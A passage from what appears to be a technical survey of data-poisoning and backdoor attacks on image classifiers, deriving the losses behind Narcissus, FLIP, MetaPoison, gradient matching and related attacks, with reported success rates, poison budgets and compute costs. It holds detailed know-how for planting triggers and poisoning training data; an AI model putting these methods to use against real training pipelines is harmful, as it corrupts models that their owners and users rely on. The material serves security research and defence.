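where $\theta_s$ are the surrogate's weights and $y$ is the image's correct label, which the attacker leaves in place. Suppose this turns the frog's output from (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) into (0.10, 0.70, 0.20). The residual becomes (−0.90, 0.70, 0.20), about nine times as long as before. The trigger is the easiest feature for the network to use in fitting the label frog, and it is the same in every poison, so the network learns to associate it with frogs.

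With 75 such poisons, or 0.15% of the training set, the attack succeeded on more than half of the test images for half of the classes. The overall length of the change was at most 300, with pixel values ranging from 0 to 255. Spread evenly over an image, that is about 5.4 per value, though individual values could change more. These victim models trained without random crops and flips, and the trigger was fully visible. With a fainter trigger, the attack needed about 300 poisons.

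Turner and colleagues also tracked the loss on the poisoned images during training. With the trigger present, the loss was as low as on clean images or lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training, so the network was relying on the trigger to classify them.

A long residual is not enough, however. In another test, Turner and colleagues made images harder to classify by adding random noise before applying the trigger. A little noise strengthened the attack, but a lot weakened it. They suggest that a network needs only a weak association with the trigger to classify an image that has no other clear features, but at test time the trigger has to override the clear features of a real plane or ship. Adversarial changes prepare the network for this because they leave strong features of a wrong class in the poison.

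An attacker can also look for hard images instead of making them. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (*Wicked Oddities*, 2024) ranked the images of one CIFAR-10 class by the length of their residuals (EL2N). They then added a striped trigger to 10% of the class, choosing images from progressively harder parts of the ranking, and found that the attack's success rate rose with difficulty.

Computing this ranking requires a network trained on all the classes. For an attacker who has images of only one class, Nguyen and colleagues used a pretrained network and chose the images whose features were farthest from their nearest neighbours in the class. This distance was moderately correlated with the original ranking measure, at 0.50. With 10% of the class poisoned, choosing images this way raised the success rate from 45.01% to 92.14% for a small patch trigger and from 60.54% to 85.42% for the striped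 trigger. The labels and triggers were the same in each comparison, so the gain comes from the choice of images. This supports the residual argument, although hard images are also unusual in other ways that could help the trigger.

### Optimising the trigger itself

Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *Narcissus*, kept the original sign of the loss but applied it to the trigger. In most backdoor attacks, the trigger is an arbitrary pattern. Zeng and colleagues instead search for one pattern $\delta$ that makes every available image of the adversarial class look more typical of that class to the surrogate:

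$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{x\in D_c}-\log p_c(x+\delta).$$

Here $D_c$ is the attacker's collection of images from the adversarial class $c$, which Zeng and colleagues call the target class. The attacker adds the finished pattern to a few of these images and submits them with their correct labels. At test time, the attacker multiplies the pattern by three and adds it to an image of any other class.

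The poisons look like the frogs that are too easy to classify to teach a network much, yet the attack works well. One reason is that the attacker also controls the test image. A pattern that raises the frog probability of any image it is added to is close to what a backdoor attacker wants, so the poisons only have to make the victim network respond to it in the same way. Clean images in the other classes don't contain the pattern, so they don't train the network to ignore it. A targeted attack on a plane lacks this advantage because the training set contains many clean planes that resemble it.

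Zeng and colleagues explain the result geometrically. The pattern points toward the inside of the adversarial class, a direction that depends mainly on the images of that class and less on a particular network's decision boundaries. The attacker therefore needs no images from the victim's other classes. For the CIFAR-10 experiments, they trained the surrogate on Tiny ImageNet, a separate collection of 200 classes, then briefly fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 images of the adversarial class, bird.

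With 25 poisons among CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, the attack succeeded on 97.36% of triggered test images. With the same number of poisons, the method of Turner and colleagues succeeded on 3.21%. On a dataset of celebrity faces, three poisons gave a success rate of 99.89%. The CIFAR-10 comparison puts the older methods at a disadvantage because most earlier studies, according to Zeng and colleagues, poisoned between 5% and 20% of the data. It still shows that a trigger optimised for the class needs far fewer poisons than an arbitrary one.

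Han and colleagues measured a lower rate in 2026 with many more poisons. They trained ResNet-18 from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 500 poisoned images, or 10% of the adversarial class. Without a defence, Narcissus succeeded on 91.2% of the 9,000 triggered test images, averaged over ten runs. They used the released code but trained all their backdoored models in the same way, for half as many passes through the data as Zeng and colleagues. Either difference could have affected the rate, so the two figures do not show that more poisons weaken the attack.

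The residual also shrinks when the attacker optimises the trigger in Narcissus. The gradient that updates the trigger starts from $p-e_c$, so it fades as the surrogate grows confident about the class. Zeng and colleagues varied how long they fine-tuned the surrogate before optimising the trigger. The success rate was 85.88% with no fine-tuning, 97.36% after five rounds and 83.80% after fifteen. They suggest that after too many rounds, the surrogate's loss on these images is already so low that little is left to improve. With fifteen rounds, the success rate fell from 90.51% after 150 steps of trigger optimisation to 83.80% after 1,000, so a lower loss on the surrogate did not guarantee a better trigger.

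### When the image carries another label

Fowl and colleagues pushed images toward a class that did not match their labels. They wanted to make a published dataset useless for training, for example so that a social media company could stop others from training on its users' photographs. They changed every image in the training set, and the victim trained from scratch. The version of their loss that aims at particular classes is

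$$\min_{\{\delta_i\}}\ \sum_i\mathcal{L}\big(F(x_i+\delta_i,\theta_s),\,g(y_i)\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon,$$

where $g$ pairs each class with a different one and no two classes share a partner. If $g$ sends dog to cat, the optimiser changes every dog until the surrogate classifies it as a cat, while the label remains dog. A network trained on these images learns to attach the label dog to the surrogate's cat features. When it later receives an unaltered cat, it classifies it as a dog.

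Perturbing dog training images toward the class cat makes the model classify cats as dogs at test time. An attacker who wants planes classified as frogs would therefore have to perturb frog images toward the class plane. In this use of the loss, $c$ is the true class of the images that the attacker wants misclassified.

Fowl and colleagues also tried a version that raises the loss on the correct label without choosing a class. Apart from the type of bound, its formula is the one Turner and colleagues used to prepare images for a trigger. Applied to a whole training set with no trigger, it lowers the trained network's accuracy on clean test images. The table gives that accuracy for ResNet-18 with a bound of 8/255.

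| Dataset | Clean training set | Loss on the correct label raised | Images pushed toward a paired class |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.56% | 6.25% | 7.25% |
| ImageNet | 66.56% | 36.63% | 1.45% |

On CIFAR-10, both versions brought accuracy below the 10% expected from guessing. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, choosing the class made a large difference. Fowl and colleagues found that without a chosen class, the optimiser can push most images into a few classes. They suspect that a network learns to ignore features spread over so many labels.

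Several checks support the explanation that the poisons contain useful features under the wrong labels. The network fitted 99.99% of the poisoned training images but correctly classified only about 6% of the same images without the perturbation. Random noise of the same size left test accuracy at 90.52%, so altering the pixels is not enough to cause the damage. Relabeling the poisons with the classes the surrogate assigned them raised test accuracy from 6.25% to 75.69%.

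These attacks cause the victim to make errors across every class, not just on a single image, although the word "targeted" can suggest otherwise. *ECLIPSE* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) calls the poisons "targeted adversarial samples" but classes the attack as indiscriminate. "Targeted" here describes how the attacker makes the poisons.

The attack also depends on having few clean images of the affected classes. When Fowl and colleagues poisoned 20% of CIFAR-10, accuracy was 93.65%, compared with 93.90% for a network trained on the clean 80% alone, so the poisons did about as much harm as removing those images. On a face recognition task, they altered only the photographs of the people they wanted to protect, and the network's accuracy on those people fell from 86% to 8%. An attack on part of a dataset can therefore work when it covers the chosen classes.

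### Attacks on whole classes

An attacker who can change labels does not need to make a frog look like a plane to the surrogate. They can take an actual plane and label it frog. Zhao and Lao, in *Towards Class-Oriented Poisoning Attacks Against Neural Networks*, start from this kind of label flipping and try to make each mislabelled image more effective. They choose a victim class, such as truck, and a class that should replace it, such as airplane. With $z_k(x)$ for the score that the surrogate gives class $k$ before the softmax, their loss for a truck is

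$$\lambda\,z_{\text{airplane}}(x)-z_{\text{truck}}(x).$$

Minimising this difference of scores strengthens the truck features and weakens any airplane features, and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two. Unlike with cross-entropy, the gradient with respect to the scores stays the same size however confident the surrogate becomes. The attacker then labels the image airplane. The intended result is still an image whose output is close to truck but whose label is airplane, with a residual near the maximum length.

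To limit the damage to other classes, Zhao and Lao also add images of those classes, with strengthened features and correct labels. They tested the attack by retraining all layers of a pretrained CIFAR-10 network on a set of images that was half poisoned. Accuracy on trucks fell by 51.14 percentage points, and no other class lost more than 5.27. Flipping the labels of unmodified truck images lowered accuracy on trucks by only 8.01 points. Flipping labels in every class lowered it by 18.42 points and also reduced accuracy on most other classes.

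The comparison supports strengthening the image's own class before changing its label. However, the attacker had a very large poison budget, and the attack is not clean-label because a person who looks at the poisons will see trucks labelled as airplanes.

### Why the loss does not single out one image

An attacker with a single target image could use the mismatched version of the loss, perturbing a frog image toward the plane class while keeping its frog label. If the output becomes (0.01, 0.98, 0.01), the residual is (−0.99, 0.98, 0.01). Judged by the residuals alone, this is an excellent poison, because the product of its residual with the target's is 1.72, almost eleven times the value for the clean frog and slightly more than the 1.535 that an exact feature collision would give.

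The weakness of this loss is that it only partly constrains a poison's feature vector. ResNet-18 represents an image with 512 numbers, which a ten-class layer reduces to ten scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the loss constrains only nine combinations of the 512 numbers and leaves the rest free. A poison can therefore be classified as a plane with near certainty without having features close to those of the attacker's target plane. Feature collision, by contrast, compares all 512 numbers with the target's.

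Such a poison pushes planes in general toward the label frog, but CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 clean planes, ten times as many as even 500 poisons. If the poisons begin to move planes across the boundary, the residuals of the clean planes grow and training moves the planes back. The mixed-data results of Fowl and colleagues fit this account, although they measured overall accuracy and did not check whether particular images changed class.

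Cross-entropy toward a class suits an attacker whose goal concerns a whole class, such as making a network associate a trigger with frogs or confuse cats with dogs. It is a poor loss to use on the poisons when the goal is to misclassify one unaltered test image. Cross-entropy on the target image fits that goal, but only as the outer loss of the two-level problem.

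## Matching soft labels

Cross-entropy toward a class uses the target image only through its class, so the attacker would get the same poisons for any plane. Soft-label matching ties the loss to one particular plane. The attacker records the surrogate's full output on the target image, $q=p(x^t)$, and changes a base image until the surrogate's output on it is the same:

$$\min_{\delta}\ D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q\,\|\,p(x^b+\delta)\big)=\sum_k q_k\log\frac{q_k}{p_k(x^b+\delta)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

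The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. The poison keeps its correct label, frog, in the training set, and the soft label is used only as a goal for the surrogate's output.

In the running example, the target image's output is (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) for frog, plane and ship, and the base image's is (0.90, 0.08, 0.02). The divergence from the first to the second is

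$$0.10\ln\tfrac{0.10}{0.90}+0.85\ln\tfrac{0.85}{0.08}+0.05\ln\tfrac{0.05}{0.02}\approx-0.220+2.009+0.046\approx1.83\text{ nats}.$$

Nearly all of the divergence comes from the plane probability. Swapping the two distributions changes the divergence to 1.77 nats. The gradient of the loss with respect to the scores is $p-q$, the residual with a soft label in place of the one-hot label. If $q$ is one-hot, the loss is the cross-entropy of the previous section.

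The attacker could also use the average output over many planes, $\bar q$. For $n$ planes with outputs $q_i$,

$$\frac1n\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i\,\|\,p)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\bar q\,\|\,p)+\frac1n\sum_i D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_i\,\|\,\bar q).$$

The last term does not depend on the poison, so matching the average is the same as matching all the planes at once. But the average loses each plane's particular features. If a second plane has the output (0.02, 0.90, 0.08), the average of the two is (0.06, 0.875, 0.065), which no longer shows the first plane's slight resemblance to a frog. An average therefore suits an attack on a class better than an attack on one image.

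### The smaller probabilities

A hard label treats all the wrong classes as equally wrong. *Partner in Crime* (Sun, Sugrim and colleagues, 2024) points out that this ignores the features that classes share, as trucks and automobiles do in CIFAR-10. In the target image's soft label, frog is twice as probable as ship, and a poison that matches the label has to reproduce that ratio.

A confident network makes the smaller probabilities so small that they hardly affect the loss. The attacker usually corrects this by dividing every score by a *temperature* $T$ before applying the softmax. A temperature above 1 flattens the distribution.

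| Temperature | Output on the target image | Output on the base image | Difference (base minus target) | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.10, 0.85, 0.05) | (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) | (0.80, −0.77, −0.03) | 1.83 |
| 2 | (0.22, 0.63, 0.15) | (0.69, 0.21, 0.10) | (0.47, −0.42, −0.05) | 0.51 |

The gradient is proportional to the difference in the fourth column. The ship entry is about 4% of the size of the frog entry at temperature 1 and about 11% at temperature 2. The smaller divergence at temperature 2 does not mean the images are more alike. Outputs that are equal at one temperature are equal at every temperature, so the choice of temperature affects which mismatches the optimiser corrects first but not what counts as a perfect match.

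A perfect match gives the poison the same residual as the target image under the label frog, as an exact feature collision would, so the product of the two residuals is again 1.535. This is slightly less than the 1.72 for the poison pushed toward the plane class. The product is linear in the poison's output $p$, so it is always largest when all of the probability is on one class, which is the true class if the target image is correctly classified. Matching the smaller probabilities therefore slightly weakens the push on the last layer. However, it makes the poison's residual point in exactly the right direction, which also reproduces the signal that backpropagation sends into the earlier layers. This goes part of the way toward matching the target's gradient, and the rest depends on the features.

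### What equal outputs leave free

Write $h_t$ and $h_p$ for the feature vectors of the target image and the poison, and $w_k$ for the row of the surrogate's last layer that belongs to class $k$. Since only the differences between scores affect the output, the two outputs are equal exactly when

$$(w_k-w_1)\cdot(h_p-h_t)=0\quad\text{for }k=2,\dots,10.$$

These nine equations constrain at most nine of the 512 directions in ResNet-18's feature space. A poison's features can differ from the target image's along any of the other directions, of which there are at least 503, without changing the surrogate's output. Matching the target's features is therefore a stricter requirement than matching its soft label.

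The number of open directions depends on the network and the number of classes. The ResNet-32 trained on CIFAR-10 in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (Dey and Islam, 2026) has only 64 features, which leaves at least 55 directions open. ResNet-18 with 100 classes would have at least 413. With the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, ResNet-18 gives 999 equations for 512 unknowns, and normally the only solution is $h_p=h_t$, so an exact match of soft labels would be a feature collision. In practice, most of the 1,000 probabilities are close to zero, so a poison's soft labels could have a very small divergence from the target's while the poison is still far from the target in feature space.

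The open directions matter because the effect of a poison on the target image depends on the product $h_t\cdot h_p$. Split each feature vector into the part that the nine equations fix, $a$, and the remainder, $b$. The fixed part is the same for both images, and the two parts are at right angles, so

$$h_t\cdot h_p=\|a\|^2+b_t\cdot b_p.$$

The loss controls only the first term. Suppose the squared length of $h_t$ is 100, of which 36 comes from $a$. An exact collision would give a product of 100. A poison with the same soft label gives 36 if its remainder is at right angles to the target's, and less if the remainders point in opposing directions. Matching soft labels therefore produces some overlap, but how much depends on how the network divides its features between the two parts. The optimiser also can't reach all directions equally easily, because the features have to come from a real image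 within the perturbation bound.

The guarantee also depends on the surrogate's last layer. Two images with equal outputs under the surrogate's weights can get different outputs from a new last layer that the victim trains, whereas two images with the same features cannot. The new layer can separate the poison from the target image along a feature direction that doesn't affect the surrogate's outputs. It can then fit the poison's frog label and still classify the target as a plane.

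A soft label constrains the poison more than a hard label does. Hard-label cross-entropy keeps falling however high the plane score rises, whereas a soft label sets a specific value for each of the nine score differences. Matching a soft label is a much weaker condition than a collision, and may be easier for an optimiser to meet within the same pixel bound.

All of this is derived from the formulas, not from measured success rates. A non-exhaustive search for triggerless image attacks published from 2024 to 2026 found none that match output distributions. The three triggerless attacks that Han and colleagues chose as representative in 2026 all match features or gradients. Xu and colleagues likewise describe existing targeted attacks as either fixing the feature extractor or approximating gradients. It is an open question whether soft-label matching would do better than hard-label cross-entropy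 against one unaltered test image.

### Soft labels written into the training data

Some published attacks replace the victim's training labels with soft labels and leave the pixels unchanged. If an image has output $p$ and the attacker gives it the label $s$, its last-layer gradient is $(p-s)h^\top$, and the attacker controls only $s$. In soft-label matching, the attacker leaves the label unchanged and changes $p$ and $h$ through the pixels.

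*Partner in Crime* applies this to federated learning, in which many participants, called clients, train a shared model on their own data and send only their weight updates to a server. The attacker controls some of the clients and wants the shared model to misclassify a whole class. In terms of the running example, the attacker first gives the planes on those clients the label frog. They then train a surrogate on the altered data and look for other classes whose gradients have a high average cosine similarity to those of the planes. Sun and colleagues call these intermediate classes. If ship is one of them, every ship on the malicious clients receives the label

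$$s=\lambda\,e_{\text{frog}}+(1-\lambda)\,e_{\text{ship}},$$

where $\lambda$ is the average cosine similarity between the surrogate's scores on ships and on planes. With $\lambda=0.3$, a ship's label becomes 30% frog and 70% ship. If the similarity is negative, the label stays as it was. Since ships and planes move the weights in similar directions, training ships part of the way toward frog should carry the planes along.

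Sun and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients and four intermediate classes. They ran it on all pairs of classes and reported the pair with the median relative gain, which differs from row to row. They measured success as the share of test images from the attacked class that the shared model assigns to the adversarial class.

| Malicious clients | Flipped labels only | With soft labels on intermediate classes |
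|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13.2% | 15.2% |
| 10% | 14.4% | 17.4% |
| 20% | 19.4% | 27.5% |
| 30% | 31.4% | 43.1% |

The relative gains run from 15.3% to 41.8%, although the abstract gives 36.9% as the upper end. The gain is only 2 percentage points when one client in 20 is malicious, and the attack still fails on most images of the attacked class in every row. The choice of classes seems to matter. When Sun and colleagues gave the same kind of labels to randomly chosen images from the other classes, the attack was weaker, and for dogs classified as cats it did worse than flipped labels alone. Their ablations do not compare soft labels with hard ones on the same images, so they do not show how much the softness contributes. The argument for soft labels is that a partial change does less harm to the accuracy of the intermediate classes.

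In some federated systems, participants share their models' class scores on common images instead of weight updates, so an attacker can falsify these soft labels directly. *Logit Poisoning Attack in Distillation-based Federated Learning and its Countermeasures* (2024) describes an attacker who shuffles the scores among the classes and then enlarges them. *Peak-Controlled Logits Poisoning Attack in Federated Distillation* (2024) adjusts the scores so that a wrong class looks plausible. Both attacks aim to lower the accuracy of the other participants' models and don't target a particular test image.

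FLIP, the attack that Jha, Hayase and Oh (2023) introduced in *Label Poisoning is All You Need*, plants a backdoor by changing labels alone. The attacker first trains a network, called the expert, in the traditional way, on images that carry the trigger and a wrong label, and saves its weights along the way. From a saved set of weights $\theta_k$, the expert's next training step leads to $\theta_{k+1}$. The attacker takes a second step from the same point, using clean images in place of the triggered ones and adjustable soft labels, and arrives at $\phi_{k+1}$. The labels are then optimised to minimise

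$$\frac{\|\theta_{k+1}-\phi_{k+1}\|^2}{\|\theta_{k+1}-\theta_k\|^2}.$$

For the last layer, the second step sums $(p_i-s_i)h_i^\top$ over the batch. By choosing the soft labels $s_i$, the attacker controls how much each clean image's feature vector $h_i$ contributes to the sum, and so looks for clean images that can together substitute for images with the trigger. Finally, the attacker converts the soft labels to ordinary ones, changing the labels of only the images where a wrong class leads the correct one by the most.

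Jha and colleagues tested FLIP on CIFAR-10 with trucks as the attacked class, deer as the adversarial class and a faint wave pattern as the trigger. With 1,000 flipped labels, 2% of the training set, a ResNet-32 classified 99.4% of triggered trucks as deer, while its accuracy on clean images fell from 92.38% to 90.68%. The same number of randomly chosen flips gave a success rate of 16.2%. A trigger that changes only three pixels was much less effective, with a success rate of 29.9% at 1,500 flips. The attack depended more on knowing the training data than on knowing the victim's architecture. With 1,500 labels chosen for a ResNet-32, it succeeded on 98.0% of triggered trucks when the victim was a ResNet-18, but the success rate was 21.8% when the attacker had only a fifth of the training images.

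Dey and Islam reproduced the result for the wave pattern in 2026, reaching a 99.7% success rate with 1,500 label flips. For a trigger made of small black-and-white patches, they got 32.4% in a single run, compared with the published 99.9%. Their patch alters nine pixels, whereas Jha and colleagues put a patch of that size in every corner of the image, which may explain part of the gap. Of the 1,500 images whose labels they flipped, Dey and Islam found that 1,297 were trucks and 1,209 were relabeled as deer, although nothing in the method restricts the flips to those classes.

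The soft-label version, softFLIP, omits the final rounding. It is meant for *knowledge distillation*, in which a user trains a student network on clean images with a teacher network's outputs as labels. An ordinary backdoored teacher classified 99.9% of triggered images as the attacker wished, but its student did so for only 0.2%. Learning to imitate the teacher on clean images did not affect the student's response to the trigger. SoftFLIP optimises the labels to implant the backdoor and mixes each one with the true label, which has weight $\alpha$. It sets a label for every training image, so its budget is not comparable with FLIP's 1,000 flips.

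Jha and colleagues also tested these labels after rounding each to a single class, which comes closest to measuring what the smaller probabilities contribute. The table lists success rates for the wave pattern.

| Weight $\alpha$ of the true label | ResNet-18, soft | ResNet-18, rounded | ResNet-32, soft | ResNet-32, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 95.6% | 90.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.8 | 86.1% | 57.3% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
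| 0.9 | 33.6% | 3.9% | 25.3% | 29.2% |

On ResNet-18, the attack was clearly stronger with soft labels, by almost 30 points in the last two rows, and accuracy on clean images was similar. On ResNet-32, soft labels made no difference beyond the noise between runs. The hard labels cannot have been made simply by rounding the mixed probabilities, because a label with more than half its weight on the true class would round back to that class, leaving no attack. The two versions may therefore differ in more than whether they keep the smaller probabilities.

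## Losses that match or simulate the victim's training

FLIP chooses labels so that a training step on clean images imitates a training step on triggered ones. An attacker who cannot change the labels can look for pixel changes that have a similar effect. The loss then measures how training on the poisoned images changes the surrogate's weights and, through them, its output on the target image. MetaPoison runs a few training steps on the surrogate and then evaluates the loss on the target. *Witches' Brew* uses gradient matching, which compares the direction in which the poisons push the weights with the direction the attacker wants, without running any training steps.

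### Simulating a few training steps

Write $X_p$ for the poisons and $G(\theta,X_p)$ for the gradient of the training loss, at the weights $\theta$, on the poisons and the clean images together. Starting from surrogate weights $\theta_0$, Huang and colleagues take two ordinary training steps of size $\alpha$,

$$\theta_1=\theta_0-\alpha\,G(\theta_0,X_p),\qquad \theta_2=\theta_1-\alpha\,G(\theta_1,X_p),$$

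and then change the poisons so as to lower the target image's loss at the new weights:

$$X_p\leftarrow X_p-\beta\,\nabla_{X_p}\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}(x^t,y^{\text{adv}};\theta_2).$$

The two training steps don't use the target image. The poisons' pixels affect the target's loss only by changing the gradients in those steps, so the attacker needs a second derivative, which measures how the training gradient changes with each pixel. Zheng and Li point out in *First-Order Efficient General-Purpose Clean-Label Data Poisoning* that the implementation takes a shortcut. It tracks the pixels' effect on the first step but treats the pixels as constants in the second.

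Two steps are very few compared with the roughly 100,000 in a full training run. Huang and colleagues defend the choice by citing an earlier theorem that, under mild conditions, the error from cutting the simulation short shrinks exponentially with the number of steps. In their tests, one step produced clearly weaker poisons, two to nine steps worked about equally well, and twelve worked slightly better.

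Poisons tuned to one surrogate at one moment of its training failed on new networks. Huang and colleagues therefore keep 24 surrogates at different stages, spread over the first two dozen epochs (an epoch is one pass through the training set). For each revision of the poisons, the algorithm copies every surrogate, runs the two simulated steps on the copy and records the target image's loss. It averages the 24 losses, adjusts the poisons' pixels to lower the average and clips them to the permitted range. The original surrogates then train for one more epoch, and any that has reached the last of these epochs starts again from new random weights. Over 100 victims, the attack succeeded 60% of the time with these restarts and 51% when each surrogate kept its first initialisation.

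The adversarial loss is a margin loss that Carlini and Wagner introduced for adversarial examples. With $z_k$ for the score of class $k$, Zheng and Li write it as

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{adv}}=\max\Big(\max_{k\neq y^{\text{adv}}}z_k(x^t)-z_{y^{\text{adv}}}(x^t),\ -\kappa\Big),$$

where $\kappa$ sets a floor. The loss is the lead that the best other class has over the adversarial class, and it is negative when the surrogate gives the target image the adversarial class. In the running example, the plane score leads the frog score by $\ln(0.85/0.10)\approx2.14$. The gradient with respect to the scores is $-1$ for frog, 1 for plane and 0 for ship, and, as with the score difference of Zhao and Lao, it keeps this size until the loss reaches the floor.

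Huang and colleagues tracked the loss in an attack that altered every frog image in CIFAR-10 to make victims classify a plane as a frog. Averaged over the surrogates, the loss fell from about 9 to about 4 and then levelled off. It never became negative, so two training steps were not enough to make the surrogates call the plane a frog. Each step has only a small effect, but these effects add up over the thousands of steps a victim takes, and victims trained on the finished poisons did misclassify the plane.

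MetaPoison adds a perturbation of at most 8/255 to each pixel, which is the usual bound, and also remaps the image's colours within a limit. Because of the remapping, the 8/255 bound is a poor guide to how visible the poisons are. Zheng and Li show a dog that MetaPoison turned green, note that green dogs are rare, and halve the colour limit in their own attack.

Two published estimates of the computation MetaPoison requires differ greatly. Huang and colleagues counted 5,760 forward and backward passes per poison, fewer than the 12,000 that Shafahi and colleagues reported for feature collision, and about 6 GPU-hours for 500 poisons. Their count excludes the preliminary training of the surrogates. Geiping and colleagues instead counted passes over the whole training set. Each simulated step also involves the clean images, so one round of steps takes about as much computation as an epoch of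 normal training. On this count, a MetaPoison attack takes almost 8,900 epochs. The second count is more relevant for large datasets because the computation grows with the number of clean images even when the number of poisons stays the same.

### MetaPoison's original results

In 2020, Huang and colleagues presented MetaPoison as the first clean-label attack to succeed against deep networks trained from scratch. On CIFAR-10 with 500 poisons, or 1% of the training set, success rates ranged from 40% to 90% across three architectures and two pairs of classes. Each rate came from ten target images and six victim models per image. The rate was 72% for ResNet20 with dog poisons and bird targets. Feature-collision poisons never succeeded on that pair at any budget. Success rates varied more with the target image than with the classes, so ten images give only a rough average.

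MetaPoison also repeated the fine-tuning experiment of Shafahi and colleagues and reached a 100% success rate with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images. Its poisons did not need to contain a faint copy of the target image, without which feature collision had failed. The attack was then tested with poisoned versions of CIFAR-10 on Google Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a classifier without disclosing its architecture. With 0.5% of the images poisoned, more than 15% of 20 trained models labeled the target bird a dog.

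The poisons worked differently from those that match features. Huang and colleagues made a two-dimensional plot of the feature vectors from one successful fine-tuning attack with five poisons. Before fine-tuning, the poisons did not overlap the target image or sit among the other images of its class. After fine-tuning, the target image had crossed to the poisons' side of the decision boundary. A two-dimensional plot can leave out a lot, but it would have shown a feature collision.

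In another test, Huang and colleagues took 500 poisons from a set of 5,000 that they had optimised together. This subset worked better than 500 poisons optimised as a separate group from the same base images, so the poisons do not depend on the whole set being present. They suggest that a larger set gives the optimiser more freedom, as extra weights do when a network trains.

### From a simulated step to a product of gradients

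A simulation of one step reduces to a simple formula. Write $g_t$ for the gradient of the target image's loss under the adversarial label and $g_p$ for the gradient of the training loss on the poisons, both with respect to the weights. As Zheng and Li derive, a training step of size $\gamma$ on the poisons changes the target image's loss by approximately

$$-\gamma\,g_p\cdot g_t.$$

An attacker who simulates one small step and lowers the target image's loss therefore increases the dot product of the two gradients. For the last layer alone, this is the product of residuals and features that links the frog to the plane. Simulating a second step also captures how the first step changes the second step's gradient, which the formula omits.

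To increase the product, the attacker still has to know how $g_p$ changes with the pixels, which is a second derivative. Zheng and Li avoid computing it. They shift the surrogate's weights slightly in the direction that would train it to classify the plane as a frog, and calculate the gradient of the training loss on the poisons with respect to their pixels before and after the shift. The difference between the two gradients approximates the second derivative multiplied by $g_t$, which is what the attacker needs.

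One revision of 500 poisons on a single VGG-13 surrogate took 36.4 seconds, compared with 71.7 for MetaPoison, and the saving on ResNet-20 was about the same. When surrogate and victim shared an architecture, the attack succeeded in 88 of 90 trials. This result doesn't isolate the effect of the loss, because Zheng and Li also blended the target image into every poison at 10% opacity. The trials also used only three target images per architecture.

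### Matching the direction of the gradient

Geiping and colleagues want the poisons to move the weights as the plane would if it carried the label frog. For $P$ poisons with individual gradients $g_i$, the attacker would therefore like

$$g_t\approx\frac1P\sum_{i=1}^P g_i$$

to hold at all the weights the victim passes through. This is too much to ask, because the lengths of gradients vary enormously during training. Geiping and colleagues give up the length and keep the direction. Their loss is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two sides:

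$$\mathcal{B}=1-\frac{g_t\cdot\sum_i g_i}{\|g_t\|\,\big\|\sum_i g_i\big\|}.$$

The loss is 0 when the gradients point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposed. Only the sum of the poisons' gradients has to match, so one poison can offset another's deviation.

The attacker optimises the poisons against a single surrogate model, trained on clean data, whose weights stay fixed. The loss uses only the target image and the poisons, so the time needed to compute it doesn't grow with the size of the dataset. The attacker doesn't need the rest of the victim's data, although somebody must have trained the surrogate. Geiping and colleagues also crop, shift and flip the poisons at random during optimisation. They restart several times from different random perturbations and keep the poisons with the lowest loss.

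They support the loss with a theorem about gradient descent. Let $g$ be the gradient of the victim's whole training loss, $\gamma$ now the angle between $g$ and $g_t$, and $L$ a bound on how fast the gradient of the adversarial loss can change. A training step of size $\alpha$ changes the adversarial loss by at most

$$-\alpha\,\|g\|\,\|g_t\|\cos\gamma+\tfrac{L}{2}\,\alpha^2\|g\|^2.$$

If the cosine is positive and the step is small enough, the victim unintentionally lowers the adversarial loss. If the cosine stays above a fixed positive value and the steps remain small enough, the gradient of the adversarial loss tends to zero.

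The theorem explains how the attack can work but does not guarantee that it will. A zero gradient does not imply a low loss. The theorem also requires the gradient of all the training data to stay aligned throughout training, but the attacker aligns only the gradient of the poisons, which make up about 1% of the training set, and only at one set of weights. Geiping and colleagues acknowledge this second gap and measured whether the alignment held. In a ResNet-18 trained on clean data, the cosine was positive at first and then turned negative, as expected once the network learns to distinguish planes from frogs. In one trained on poisoned data, the cosine stayed positive on average through every epoch.

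The paper compares losses by running feature collision and bullseye polytope in its own attack procedure, with the same single surrogate and the same random crops and flips. The victims were trained from scratch on CIFAR-10 with 1% of the training images poisoned. Each rate in the table is based on ten target images, with eight victims per image.

| Loss | Six-layer network, bound 32/255 | ResNet-18, bound 16/255 |
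|---|---|---|
| Gradient matching | 86.25% | 90.00% |
| Bullseye polytope | 78.75% | 3.75% |
| Feature collision | 52.50% | 1.25% |
| MetaPoison | 35.00% | 42.50% |

The gap between gradient matching and bullseye polytope is within the uncertainty from testing ten target images on the small network, but exceeds it on ResNet-18. The MetaPoison row is less comparable because Geiping and colleagues ran that attack with its own code, which had been tuned for a bound of 8/255. On the small network, they used a bound of 16/255 for MetaPoison because it did worse with 32/255.

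Optimising the poisons with the random crops and flips raised the attack's success rate from 32.5% to 91.25% against a ResNet-18 victim that used them in training. When neither the attacker nor the victim used them, the attack succeeded every time.

The reduced computation made it practical to attack ImageNet, which has more than one million images. At a budget of 0.05% and a bound of 8/255, gradient matching poisoned a new ResNet-18 in eight of only ten trials, with one victim each. Making a set of poisons took less than four GPU-hours, while Geiping and colleagues estimated that MetaPoison would take over 500 GPU-days. They also tried one target image on Google Cloud AutoML with a much larger bound of 32/255. The adversarial class reached the top five predictions in all five runs but came first in only one.

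### How the losses relate in the last layer

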